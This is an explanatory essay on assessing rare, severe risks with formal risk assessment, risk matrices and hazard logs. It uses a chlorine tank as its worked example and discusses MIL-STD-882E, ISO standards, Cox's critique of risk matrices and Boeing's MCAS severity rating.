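# Assessing rare, severe risks with hazard logs and risk acceptance criteria

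## Hazards, risks and the steps of a formal assessment

A formal risk assessment is a procedure for deciding, in writing and usually in advance, whether a system that could hurt people is safe enough to build or run. Engineers use it for aircraft, railways, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and medical devices. The details differ between industries, but the order of work is much the same. The assessors decide how much risk they will accept, list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each would be, compare the result with the acceptable level, and change the system if the risk is too high.

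A water treatment works might keep liquid chlorine under pressure in a steel tank and dose it into the water to kill bacteria. The tank could burst. Chlorine is poisonous to breathe, so a burst could kill people working on the site and, if the wind blew towards them, some people living nearby.

### The terms, applied to the tank

The chlorine under pressure is a *hazard*, which ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, defines as a potential source of harm. The guide, from two international standards bodies, advises writers of safety standards on how to deal with risk. It defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. An *accident*, which US military standards call a mishap, is an event in which the hazard causes harm, as when the steel gives way, the gas escapes and somebody breathes it. Guide 51 does not define "accident".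 It uses the slightly wider term "hazardous event", meaning an event that *can* cause harm. A small leak that the wind carries off over an empty field is a hazardous event but not an accident.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if the accident happened, and *likelihood* is how probable the accident is over a stated period, such as a year. *Risk* combines the two, so it can change while the hazard stays the same. If the tank were moved from the edge of a town to the middle of a desert, the chlorine and the pressure would still be the same hazard, but there would be very little risk because hardly anybody would be there to be hurt. The risk that remains once the works has its safety measures in place is the *residual risk*, and there is always some. ISO/IEC therefore define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, not from all risk, and they advise against the word "safe" where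 readers might take it for a guarantee.

A much broader definition of risk is also widely used. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. (ISO last confirmed that edition in 2023, and a draft of the third edition is now before its committee.) On this definition, a possible fall in the price of chlorine is a risk to the water company, just as a burst tank is. That makes sense for a manager drawing up a business plan, but it is awkward for an engineer responsible for the tank because it puts a saving on supplies and a neighbour's death under one heading. ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and IEC's *risk* (2013), an entry in the official vocabulary of electrical engineering, uses the same wording. From here on, risk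 has this second meaning.

ISO 31000 is still useful for its sequence of steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adapts that sequence but gives priority to Guide 51 on what the work is meant to prevent. Its five steps are planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation (or reduction).

### Planning and criteria

Before anybody inspects the tank, the assessors have to decide whether to assess the tank alone or include the pipework and the lorry that refills it. They list the people whom a burst could reach: staff, delivery drivers and neighbours. They also record what the tank is for and how people are likely to misuse it. ISO/IEC ask assessors to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. For example, *Learning from Ignorance*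 (Thomson, 2013), a short history of pressure vessel failures, describes nineteenth-century operators who ran their steam boilers above the nominal maximum pressure whenever they needed more power.

Planning also includes setting the *risk acceptance criterion*, the rule for what level of risk is acceptable and who may accept it. The rule must be set before the risk is estimated, because an assessor who already has the estimate will be tempted to fit the limit to it. ISO/IEC base the tolerable level on the current values of society, a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost. They also want the level reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable. Suppose the water company decides that no worker may face more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because the tank bursts.

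### Identification

The next step is to list the ways the tank could fail. Some of them follow from knowledge of materials. Thomson's list for old boilers includes designs based on a wrong idea of the metal's strength, stress around rivet holes, cracks and impurities in the steel, bad repairs, corrosion, and fatigue from repeated cycles of pressure. Excess pressure matters for modern vessels too. *The response of large pressure vessels in the process industries*, a literature review from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), arose from the regulator's concern that some vessels in the country could meet pressures above those current design codes allow.

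Other entries come from accidents that have already happened. O'Donnell, Phillips and Winter (2004), in *A New Estimate of the Likelihood of Spontaneous Catastrophic Failure*, searched ten incident databases for tanks of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) that had burst in normal operation because a manufacturing defect had grown until the steel fractured. They screened perhaps 20,000 separate events and found four candidates, but judged that all four almost certainly had some other explanation. The rejected cases are still useful sources of entries. In Japan in 1962, hydrogen sulphide in the stored propane helped a crack to grow through a weld. In the United States in 1984, corrosion products jammed a relief valve shut on a vessel of natural gas liquids, the pressure rose, and the weather was cold enough (−23°C) to have made the steel brittle. Someone who assessed that vessel part by part might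 have logged corrosion, a stuck valve and cold steel as separate entries without considering that they could occur together.

The assessors enter each hazard in the *hazard log*, the continually updated record of hazards, assessments, measures and decisions. The log can include only hazards that somebody has thought of. ISO/IEC acknowledge this limit when they describe "safe" as the state of being protected from *recognized* hazards.

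### Analysis

The analysis step assigns each entry a likelihood and a severity. Many organisations rate both in broad categories and read the risk level from a grid called a *risk matrix*. For pressure vessels, HSE (2017) also gives a rate of catastrophic failure of 2 to 6 per million vessel-years and normally advises using the lower figure. A vessel-year is one vessel in service for one year. The rate comes from work on chlorine tanks at water treatment plants, so it fits this tank unusually well. It applies only if the vessel meets a recognised design standard and the operator complies well with health and safety law.

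A burst is not yet a death. ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into three parts: whether anyone is exposed, whether the hazardous event occurs, and whether the person can avoid or limit the harm. Suppose one worker spends a quarter of the hours in the year near the tank and, if it burst, would have an 80 per cent chance of failing to get away (both figures are invented for the illustration). Then

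probability of death per year = 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.25 × 0.8 = 4 × 10⁻⁷,

or one chance in two and a half million.

If a second chlorine tank stands beside the first, a bursting vessel can fly into its neighbour and burst that too, releasing about twice as much gas. HSE estimates the frequency of this double burst by assuming that the vessel splits along its length, that half of such splits would drive it into the next tank, and that a quarter of the impacts would break that tank open. Together, the two fractions make one eighth, so the double burst has a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 8, or one in four million per year. HSE describes this as "very much an estimate" and recommends further advice if the double burst turns out to dominate the assessment. The frequency of the worse accident therefore depends more on assumption than that of the single burst. This is common, because severe accidents tend to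 need several things to go wrong at once and people have seldom observed the whole sequence.

### Evaluation

Evaluation is a comparison. The worker's risk is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year, the company's limit is 10⁻⁶, and the tank passes.

The tank passes at that failure rate, but HSE's bibliography includes a source with a much higher one. Smith and Warwick's survey of British pressure vessels between 1962 and 1978 gave 42 catastrophic failures per million vessel-years, twenty-one times the figure above. At that rate, the worker's risk is 8.4 × 10⁻⁶, more than eight times the limit. The survey is old and covered boilers as well as other vessels, and two reviews in 2006 supported HSE's continued use of its lower rates, so there are decent reasons to prefer them here. But the result depends on whether the tank really belongs with the well-built and well-run vessels, which an assessor has to establish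 by looking at the tank and at the people who run it.

### Reduction, and its order

If the risk is too high, the company has to reduce it. ISO/IEC prescribe trying safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, such as warnings and instructions.

For the chlorine tank, safe design could mean keeping less chlorine on site, or disinfecting the water with sodium hypochlorite solution, a strong bleach that needs no pressurised gas. Protective devices would include a relief valve to let out excess pressure and an alarm that sounds when it detects chlorine. Signs, training and operating instructions come last. ISO/IEC rank the measures in this order because a measure that is part of the design is likely to go on working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. The relief valve that corrosion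 jammed shut in 1984 was a protective device that failed, and the boiler operators who exceeded the maximum pressure chose to ignore an instruction.

A safer design can introduce new hazards. Sodium hypochlorite gives off chlorine when mixed with acid, which can happen if a driver connects a delivery hose to the wrong tank. ISO/IEC warn against measures that lower one risk but create an intolerable new one. The assessors therefore add the new hazard to the log and repeat the steps until the residual risk meets the criterion.

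ISO 31000 uses the term "treatment" for this step, which is broader than "reduction". Ziosi and colleagues note that treatment can include transferring a risk or accepting it. A company that insures its tank against bursting transfers the financial loss to its insurer, but the people near the tank are in as much danger as before.

### Where the practice came from

For most of the nineteenth century, engineers learned about burst vessels from actual failures. By the end of the century, Thomson writes, boilers were exploding almost daily, and people treated the explosions as acts of God. In 1866 a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began insuring only boilers it had inspected, which reduced the danger. In 1905 a boiler exploded through the roof of the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people, and another exploded at a shoe factory in Lynn the next year. Massachusetts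 then adopted the strictest boiler inspection laws in the country, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first boiler code in 1914. By about 1970 the rate of explosions in the United States had fallen to almost zero, even though steam pressures had risen greatly. Thomson credits better steel, welding, inspection and operation, along with a better understanding of how metal fractures. Because explosions had been so frequent, people could tell from the number of accidents whether the new rules were working.

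Missile and reactor engineers could not risk learning that way, and they shaped much of today's formal procedure. In the early 1960s engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, for the launch controls of the American Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing then applied the method to aircraft. The US military issued its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. According to the Department of Defense's *System Safety*, the current version applies from the start of a programme to the disposal of the equipment and has eight elements, including a documented decision to accept the remaining risk. Nuclear engineers went on to calculate accident frequencies for whole power stations, notably in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. They still needed failure rates for the parts, and ordinary industry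 was one possible source. Smith and Warwick wrote their survey of British vessels with the pressurised circuits of reactors in mind. The chemical industry made the same kind of calculation in studies of the plants on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary and at Rijnmond near Rotterdam. HSE lists vessel failure rates of 10 per million vessel-years from the Canvey data and 6 from Rijnmond.

### When there is nothing to count

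Early definitions of risk reflected the older habit of counting events. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined risk by the "probable rate of occurrence" of a hazard causing harm, but by the 1999 edition the term was "probability". A rate suits events that repeat. Assessors can also assign a probability to an event that has never happened, but they then have to base it on something other than a count of such events.

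The LPG tanks show that when no failure has clearly occurred, the record can give only an upper limit on the failure rate. O'Donnell and colleagues had some 750 million vessel-years of experience to draw on and no clear case of the failure they were looking for. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit was 4.4 failures per billion vessel-years for small tanks and about 900 per billion for large ones. The limit for large tanks is some two hundred times higher, even though none had clearly failed in this way, because far fewer have been in service, about 3.4 million vessel-years' worth. This higher limit reflects the shorter operating record and is little evidence about the steel. In a note to the writers of standards, ISO/IEC make the general point that the absence of an incident history does not necessarily imply a low risk.

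LPG tanks are a familiar technology, and even the worst burst has a limited reach. Other systems have hardly any operating history, and an accident in one of them might kill more people than any industrial accident on record. The criterion would have to cover a loss that nobody has experienced, there would be no past accidents to base the hazard log on, and a safety measure could be useless for years without anyone finding out. The procedure was developed around accidents that were frequent enough to count, which raises the question of how each step works when the event has never occurred and could be immense.

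## Scoring likelihood and severity in a risk matrix

Assessors who cannot count past accidents usually use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity categories, to decide which hazards to work on first. They can fill it in without a failure rate, which makes it useful for rare accidents, but its categories tend to be widest at the rare and severe end of the scale.

### The US military matrix

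MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, dates from May 2012 and contains a well-known risk matrix. A briefing by two Pentagon officials, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), lists a September 2023 amendment called Change 1 and 62 gaps that a working group had found in the standard. It also mentions a possible new edition. Local safety rules from May 2026 cite the Change 1 version (Department of the Air Force, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, 2026). The categories below come from the 2012 text.

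| Severity | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
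| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no working day, minimal environmental damage, or a loss below $100,000 |

The standard describes its probability levels in words. "Remote", for instance, means unlikely but possible in the life of an item. The example figures beside each level here come from an optional appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
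| Frequent (A): 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E): below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "Eliminated", is for hazards that the designers have removed entirely. Training, warnings and protective equipment never qualify a hazard for this level. The risk level given by the matrix helps determine who must sign for the risk.

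### Scoring the chlorine tank

If the tank at the water treatment works burst, it could kill the worker who spends time near it, so the severity is Catastrophic. A single death is enough for that category, so the assessor doesn't need to consider how many neighbours the gas might also reach.

The probability has to refer to the same outcome as the severity, so the right figure is the chance of the worker's death, not of a burst. The earlier estimate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is below one in a million, so the probability level is Improbable, the code is 1E and the risk is Medium.

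However, the verbal definitions refer to the life of an item, and a tank lasts longer than a year. Suppose the tank lasts 40 years and the company owns a hundred like it, each with one worker nearby.

| What the assessor counts | Expected deaths | Level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank for one year | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | Improbable | Medium |
| One tank for 40 years | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Remote | Serious |
| A hundred tanks for 40 years | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | Occasional | High |

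The rows use different denominators for the same steel, chlorine and worker. The Department of Defense allows any of these denominators, as well as flight hours, missile firings and miles driven, and requires each programme to record the definition it used. A reader who sees only a "Medium" rating cannot tell which denominator was used.

The matrix also hides the disagreement between HSE's failure rate and Smith and Warwick's, which decided whether the tank met the company's limit. Over a 40-year life, the two rates give probabilities of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Both are Remote, so the risk is Serious either way and the assessor has no reason to find out which rate is right. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) calls this *range compression*. Assigning a category replaces the assessor's more precise estimate with the category's full range, and the upper limit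 of the Remote range is a thousand times the lower limit.

### One death and a million deaths

Two of the categories are open-ended. Catastrophic starts at one death and has no upper limit, and Improbable covers probabilities from one in a million down towards zero. A rare disaster belongs in the bottom left cell, where these two categories meet.

An accident that would kill one person and an accident that would kill a million are both rated 1E, Medium, if each has a probability of 10⁻⁷. The expected number of deaths (probability times deaths) is 0.0000001 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If the probability of the larger accident rises to just under one in a million, its expected deaths rise to nearly 0.9, but it remains Medium. An accident that kills one person with a probability of two in a million has only 0.000002 expected deaths, but it is rated Serious. The matrix therefore ranks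 the larger accident as the lower risk, even though its expected number of deaths is about 450,000 times higher.

Minor harm can also be rated Medium if it happens often enough. For example, a knock that happens constantly but never causes anyone to miss a day's work is Negligible in severity and Frequent in likelihood.

The bottom row has no lower limit, so the matrix gives engineers no incentive to reduce a probability that is already in it. Cutting the probability of the million-death accident from 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ makes it nine hundred times less likely but leaves the score unchanged. Splitting a hazard, however, can improve the score without reducing the risk. If a fatal accident has ten separate causes, each with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷, assessors who enter each cause as its own hazard get ten Mediums, but a single entry has a total probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ and is Serious. *Can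 Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) reports that ISO's guidance on assessment techniques lists among the matrix's limitations that no number of low risks can be declared equal to a medium one.

The standard allows a programme to use its own version of the matrix with formal approval, so a programme could add columns for a hundred deaths or a million. This addresses part of the problem. A later section discusses losses too severe for any top column.

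### What Cox proved

The military grid might simply be a poor design. The American risk analyst Tony Cox asked whether any grid could do much better. Cox (2008), in *What’s Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, takes risk to be probability multiplied by severity and sets three conditions for a matrix whose colours agree with that product:

- *Weak consistency*: every risk in the top category (red) is larger than every risk in the bottom one (green).
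- *Betweenness*: if probability and severity both rise along a straight line from a green cell to a red one, the line passes through some other colour on the way, so that a slight change cannot turn green into red.
- *Consistent colouring*: as far as possible, risks of equal size have the same colour.

These modest requirements rule out many colorings. A red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Risk rises along the shared edge, so a point just inside the red cell at the low end is a smaller risk than a point just inside the green cell at the high end, which breaks weak consistency. The column for the lowest probabilities cannot contain a red cell either, because that cell would extend down to zero probability and include risks smaller than some of the green ones elsewhere. The same applies to the row for the lowest severities.

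Rare disasters fall in the lowest-probability column. Krisper reproduces Cox's consistent colourings for grids that divide each scale into equal parts. A three-by-three grid has only one such colouring, and it makes every event with a probability below a third green, including the most severe. This follows from the arithmetic if severity has a maximum. If the worst possible outcome scores 100, a less than one-in-three chance of it has an expected score below about 33. Without a maximum, the lowest-probability column contains risks of every size, so no single colour suits it.

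The military matrix meets these conditions better than one might expect, at least when the losses are in dollars. The smallest High risk is a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000 in both cases. The largest Low risk has an expected loss of just under $1,000, so High always exceeds Low, as weak consistency requires. But some Medium risks are smaller than some Low ones. A loss of nearly $1 million with a probability below one in a million is Medium, although its expected loss is less than a dollar, while a loss of nearly $100,000 with a probability of almost one in a hundred is Low, although its expected loss is nearly $1,000. The matrix therefore overrates rare accidents of moderate size, though it can grossly underrate rare, immense ones.

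Colours rank two hazards reliably only when one is red and the other green, because the middle category overlaps both. Krisper's three-by-three grid has five green cells, three middle ones and one red. If hazards were scattered evenly over it, the chance that a random pair had one green and one red would be 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or about 12 per cent. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of random pairs. Random pairs are a harsh test, since many will be close together and a manager may not care which of two similar hazards comes first. That objection does not apply to the example of one death and a million deaths, because those hazards are so far apart.

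### The fuel leak

Cox's example of an outright reversal uses *MIL-STD-882C*, the 1993 edition of the same standard. In Krisper's retelling, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. An ounce is a Negligible spill, while ten pounds is Marginal or even Critical, so the first leak is rated Medium risk and the second High, even though the first spills more fuel over a week.

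Over a week, the first leak releases

1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds,

which is more than five times as much as the second. The 2012 matrix would still rank them the wrong way round, as Medium and Serious if the ten-pound spill counts as Marginal.

Scoring the first leak as one hazard, a fuel system that loses 52.5 pounds a week, would work. But the assessor would have to calculate that total first, and would then already know which leak is worse.

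### Worse than a coin toss

Cox claims that a risk matrix can be worse than using no matrix when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe accidents tend to be less likely.

Vatanpour and colleagues set out the argument for a grid of two by two. Each scale runs from low to high, two highs make a High risk, two lows make a Low risk, and one of each makes a Medium. Suppose that every hazard obeys the rule

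frequency = z − severity.

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, and frequency equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.65 then has frequency 0.10 and is rated Medium, with a product of 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.40 and is rated Low, but its product is 0.14, more than twice as large. Along this line, every Medium hazard has a product below 0.125, and every Low hazard has a product of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of Medium and Low hazards in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would rank half of them correctly on average.

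Likelihood and severity are also negatively correlated in real risks, although the straight line is artificial. Industries put most effort into preventing their worst accidents, which, as Vatanpour and colleagues point out, makes those accidents rarer. The researchers looked for this effect in data on twelve infections that Canadian patients could have caught from donated blood between 1987 and 1996. The frequencies ranged from less than one in a million for a leukaemia virus to 0.9 for the Epstein–Barr virus. Severity fell as frequency rose, with a correlation of −0.81.

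Their matrix produced no reversals among the actual infections. Every infection it rated Medium had a higher calculated risk than any it rated Low, although risks in the Low group ranged a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3. Reversals appeared only after the researchers fitted a curve to the data and generated four imaginary infections to fill a gap in the middle. Two of these were rated Medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while the TT virus, a common and mostly harmless infection, was rated Low with an estimated risk of 10. The study confirms that Cox's problem can arise with realistic numbers, but gives little evidence that the problem is common.

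It also used a logarithmic scale, with each category ten times the one before, which probably helped. The frequencies came from experience, but the researchers assigned the severities themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV. HIV had a risk of 0.1, against 40 for cytomegalovirus, a common infection that they rated low in severity. This order depends on their judgement that a case of HIV is a thousand times as bad as a case of cytomegalovirus. For a catastrophe that nobody has experienced, an assessor would have to judge severity in the same way, and without observed frequencies.

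### Multiplying labels

Many organisations number the categories and then multiply or add the numbers. Krisper objects that these numbers are *ordinal*, meaning that, like places in a race, they show order but not the distances between categories. Writing "high" and "moderate" as 3 and 2 makes it look valid to multiply them, though nobody would multiply the words.

The numbers assigned to the categories can determine which hazard ranks higher. Suppose a rare catastrophe is in the lowest of five likelihood categories and the highest of five severity categories, while a lesser hazard is in the second-lowest likelihood category and the middle severity category. With the usual labels from 1 to 5, the catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the lesser hazard scores 2 × 3 = 6. With labels that double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), which Krisper lists as another common scheme, the catastrophe scores 1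 × 16 = 16 and the lesser hazard scores 2 × 4 = 8, so the ranking reverses although neither hazard has changed.

In one example, Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with an aircraft that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales, the car has a medium impact (2) and a high frequency (3), for a score of 6. The aircraft has a very high impact (4) but a low frequency (1), for a score of 4. The car therefore scores higher, even though it leaks only 26 litres a year and the aircraft leaks 200. Krisper mistakenly puts the car's yearly leakage at about 100 litres, so he understates the difference.

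*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) routinely does this multiplication. Engineers go through a product part by part, ask how each part could fail, and rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. The product of the three ratings is the *risk priority number*. A life-threatening failure might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a tiresome fault that is more common and harder to detect might score 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. Krisper adds that a failure that is easy to detect gets a much lower number even though the hazard is just as bad. The severity scale is also a problem for rare disasters, because the worst outcome, however bad, counts for only ten times as much as the mildest.

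ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, adds ratings instead. Severity runs from 1 to 3. Exposure, which is how often a vehicle is in the situation where the failure would matter, runs from 1 to 4. Controllability runs from 1 to 3, with 3 for the failures that the driver is least able to control. A total of 6 or less requires only ordinary quality management. Totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 give safety levels A to D, with stricter requirements at each level for how the manufacturer develops the part. The total does not include the probability that the part fails.

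Addition is easier to defend than multiplication here because the scales are roughly logarithmic. If each step on a scale means "ten times as much", adding the steps is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. But the boundaries between levels are vague. Exposure level 2 is "a few times a year" for most drivers and level 3 is "once a month or more often" for an average one, so a situation that arises eight times a year doesn't clearly belong to either. An assessor may also use the share of driving time instead of the number of occasions, which can change the rating. Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case from D to C halves the development effort, so a manufacturer has good reason to prefer the reading that gives C.

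The US military has moved away from this arithmetic to risk codes that people are unlikely to multiply. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a consultant's presentation on the revised standard, Gill (2012) notes that the revision replaced the old risk values of 1 to 20 with codes such as 1A and 3C.

### Which accident to score

A severity rating depends on which outcome the assessor imagines. A burst tank might hurt nobody or might kill a street full of people, but the matrix allows only one severity rating for it.

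The UK government's 2025 National Risk Register deals with this by describing one *reasonable worst-case scenario* for each risk, which is the worst plausible version of the event after highly unlikely variations are excluded. The register places each scenario on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The lowest likelihood level is anything below 0.2 per cent over the assessment period, and the highest impact level is anything above 1,000 deaths. The pandemic scenario, with about 840,000 deaths, is therefore on the same impact level as an accident that kills 1,001 people.

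This method is weak for assessing rare, severe risks because it discards the extreme variations before anyone scores them. In 2021 a House of Lords committee, in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, criticised the underlying government assessment for giving too little weight to unlikely but very destructive events, partly because it looked only two years ahead. The government has since extended the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards. In its first report, in 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that planners had relied too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

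### A severity rating that depended on pilots

Severity ratings sometimes assume that someone will step in and prevent the worst outcome. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight control function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing had to rate the severity of MCAS operating when it should not. In a 2019 review of the assessment, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had rated this failure "major" in normal flight, two levels below "catastrophic" on the aviation scale.

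The rating assumed that the pilots would recognise the problem and quickly counteract it. Boeing had tested the unwanted tail movement in a simulator, but without the sensor failure that was likely to cause it, which also sets off several other warnings. A sensor failed in this way on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crews faced a shaking control column, conflicting instrument readings and repeated nose-down movements at once. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the outcome catastrophic.

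The rating affected the design. Under US certification guidance, a "major" failure may have a probability of up to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, but a catastrophic failure must have a probability below about 10⁻⁹, and no single fault may cause it. MCAS acted on the reading of one sensor, which would not have been allowed if Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic.

The severity rating was really an estimate of how likely two busy people were to do the right thing within seconds. ISO 26262 rates this likelihood separately, as controllability, so a reviewer can see and challenge the estimate. MIL-STD-882E advises against relying only on procedures and training when a hazard is Catastrophic or Critical. But that advice doesn't help if the assessor has already lowered the severity by assuming the procedures will work.

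### Different raters, different cells

Britain's National Health Service requires its risk matrix to give consistent results when staff from different professions use it. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning in ISO's guidance that use of a matrix is very subjective and that there "tends to be significant variation between raters".

Ball and Watt tested this in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), using hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazard, and long reflection and learning did little to reduce the scatter. Ball and Watt traced the disagreements to the assessors' differing beliefs and worldviews, which assessors have no reason to state when they fill in a matrix. These were everyday hazards that people can picture and that have accident records. Assessors are unlikely to agree better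 about events that have never happened.

Krisper also mentions that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. This matters for rare catastrophes because they belong at the ends of both the likelihood and severity scales. An assessor who avoids "Improbable" will overstate the risk, one who avoids "Catastrophic" will understate it, and the finished matrix doesn't show which has happened.

### What the defenders say

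Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends the matrix, concedes many of these faults and agrees that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings. He argues that a matrix still presents complicated information concisely and helps a workshop produce timely results. He also argues that the critics study poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information that people put into them. He compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not reflect how people use the drug.

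Engineers who argue about whether a burst is Remote or Occasional may well learn something about the tank, and Cox's theorems do not cover that benefit. But the uses Pickering lists in *Risk matrices* go beyond discussion. They include ranking risks, justifying a proposal, and demonstrating that a safety measure has worked, all of which depend on the rating being right. Krisper says there is little or no evidence that matrices improve decisions. Such evidence would be hard to get, he says, because years may pass before an assessor finds out whether a rating was any good, and he admits that this applies to numerical methods too. When the event is very rare, the assessor will probably never find out.

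The matrix has some value as a coarse filter, even for rare disasters. In the military version, no accident that could kill someone is rated Low, so a hazard that could kill a million people will pass the first sorting. But so will every ladder from which someone could fall and die, and the matrix doesn't help assessors choose among these hazards. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should "inform, but not drive" decisions, which here means that assessors need another way to rank the hazards.

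Logarithmic scales remove the worst ranking reversals if every category on both axes is ten times the one before and neither axis has an open end. Cells on the same diagonal then have roughly equal expected losses. The example probability levels in MIL-STD-882E come close to this at the frequent end, where adjacent levels differ by a factor of ten. To distinguish one death from a million deaths, a designer would need six more severity categories and enough probability levels below one in a million to match.

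An assessor would still have to decide between a probability of 10⁻⁸ and one of 10⁻¹⁰, so using the matrix would no longer avoid the need to estimate a number. The matrix also allows only one cell per hazard. An assessor who believes the probability of a disaster is between one in a million and one in a billion would need three of its rows, but has to choose one and leave the rest of that range out of the record.

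## What a hazard log records and who signs it

A hazard log records in one place where each risk score came from, what the engineers did about the risk and who accepted the risk that was left. Without this information, the score is of little use later. ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, says the name is somewhat misleading because the log also covers accidents, the sequences of events that lead to them, safety measures and the reasons for accepting a risk.

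### The fields

The Department of Defense calls its hazard log a hazard tracking system and requires at least eight fields. The invented entry below shows those fields for one hazard at the water treatment works, on the day the assessors open the entry. Its codes come from the US military matrix.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Liquid chlorine under pressure in a tank that a delivery driver can overfill |
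| Associated mishap | The liquid warms and expands, the relief valve sticks, the tank bursts and the gas kills a worker |
| Risk assessments | Initial: 1C, High. Target: 1D, Serious |
| Measures identified | Disinfect with hypochlorite instead; add a level sensor that shuts the filling valve; train the drivers |
| Measures selected | Sensor and training |
| Hazard status | Open |
| Verification of risk reduction | None yet |
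| Risk acceptances | None yet |

The risk assessment field can also hold scores for particular events, such as a trial of equipment that still lacks some of its safety devices.

*Hazard Tracking System Requirements and Options* (Thacker, 2012), a consultant's presentation on the standard, recommends naming a source, a mechanism and an outcome. In this entry they are the pressurised chlorine, the overfilling and the worker's death. An engineer could not work out what to fix from an entry that read only "chlorine". The presentation also lists optional fields, including the people who must act and the version of the hardware or software that the entry covers. The version matters because a signature for one design is weak evidence that the next is acceptable.

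The Ministry of Defence suggests a log in five parts. The first describes the system, its intended use and the scoring scales. The second lists accidents, the third hazards, the fourth gives the current level of risk, and the fifth is a journal of what was entered and when. Accidents and hazards have separate lists because one accident can have many causes and one hazard can lead to several accidents. For instance, a burst tank could result from overfilling, corrosion or a collision with a lorry.

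ASEMS also advises that one administrator should edit the log and everyone else should only be able to read it. The administrator should never delete a hazard, but should close any that no longer matters, mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and give the reason. An investigator can then reconstruct what the engineers knew at the time. ASEMS warns that the log could be used in legal proceedings.

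A general risk register is usually broader and less detailed than a hazard log. It may cover late deliveries, rising costs and bad publicity, with a line or two and a named owner for each. A hazard log covers harm from one specified system and traces each hazard through to the evidence that the safety measures work. The Ministry of Defence also gives each safety measure its own owner, because a designer may be responsible for a valve and a training department for the drivers. The overall risk stays with whoever holds the delegated authority for the project.

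### From opening to closure, and back

Suppose the assessors think there is a one-in-ten chance that, at some point in the tank's 40-year life, a driver will overfill it and the chlorine will then warm enough to threaten the steel. They give the relief valve a one-in-ten chance of sticking. From the earlier example, a burst has a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 chance of killing the worker. The initial probability is therefore

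0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻³,

which is Occasional. With a Catastrophic severity, that makes the risk High.

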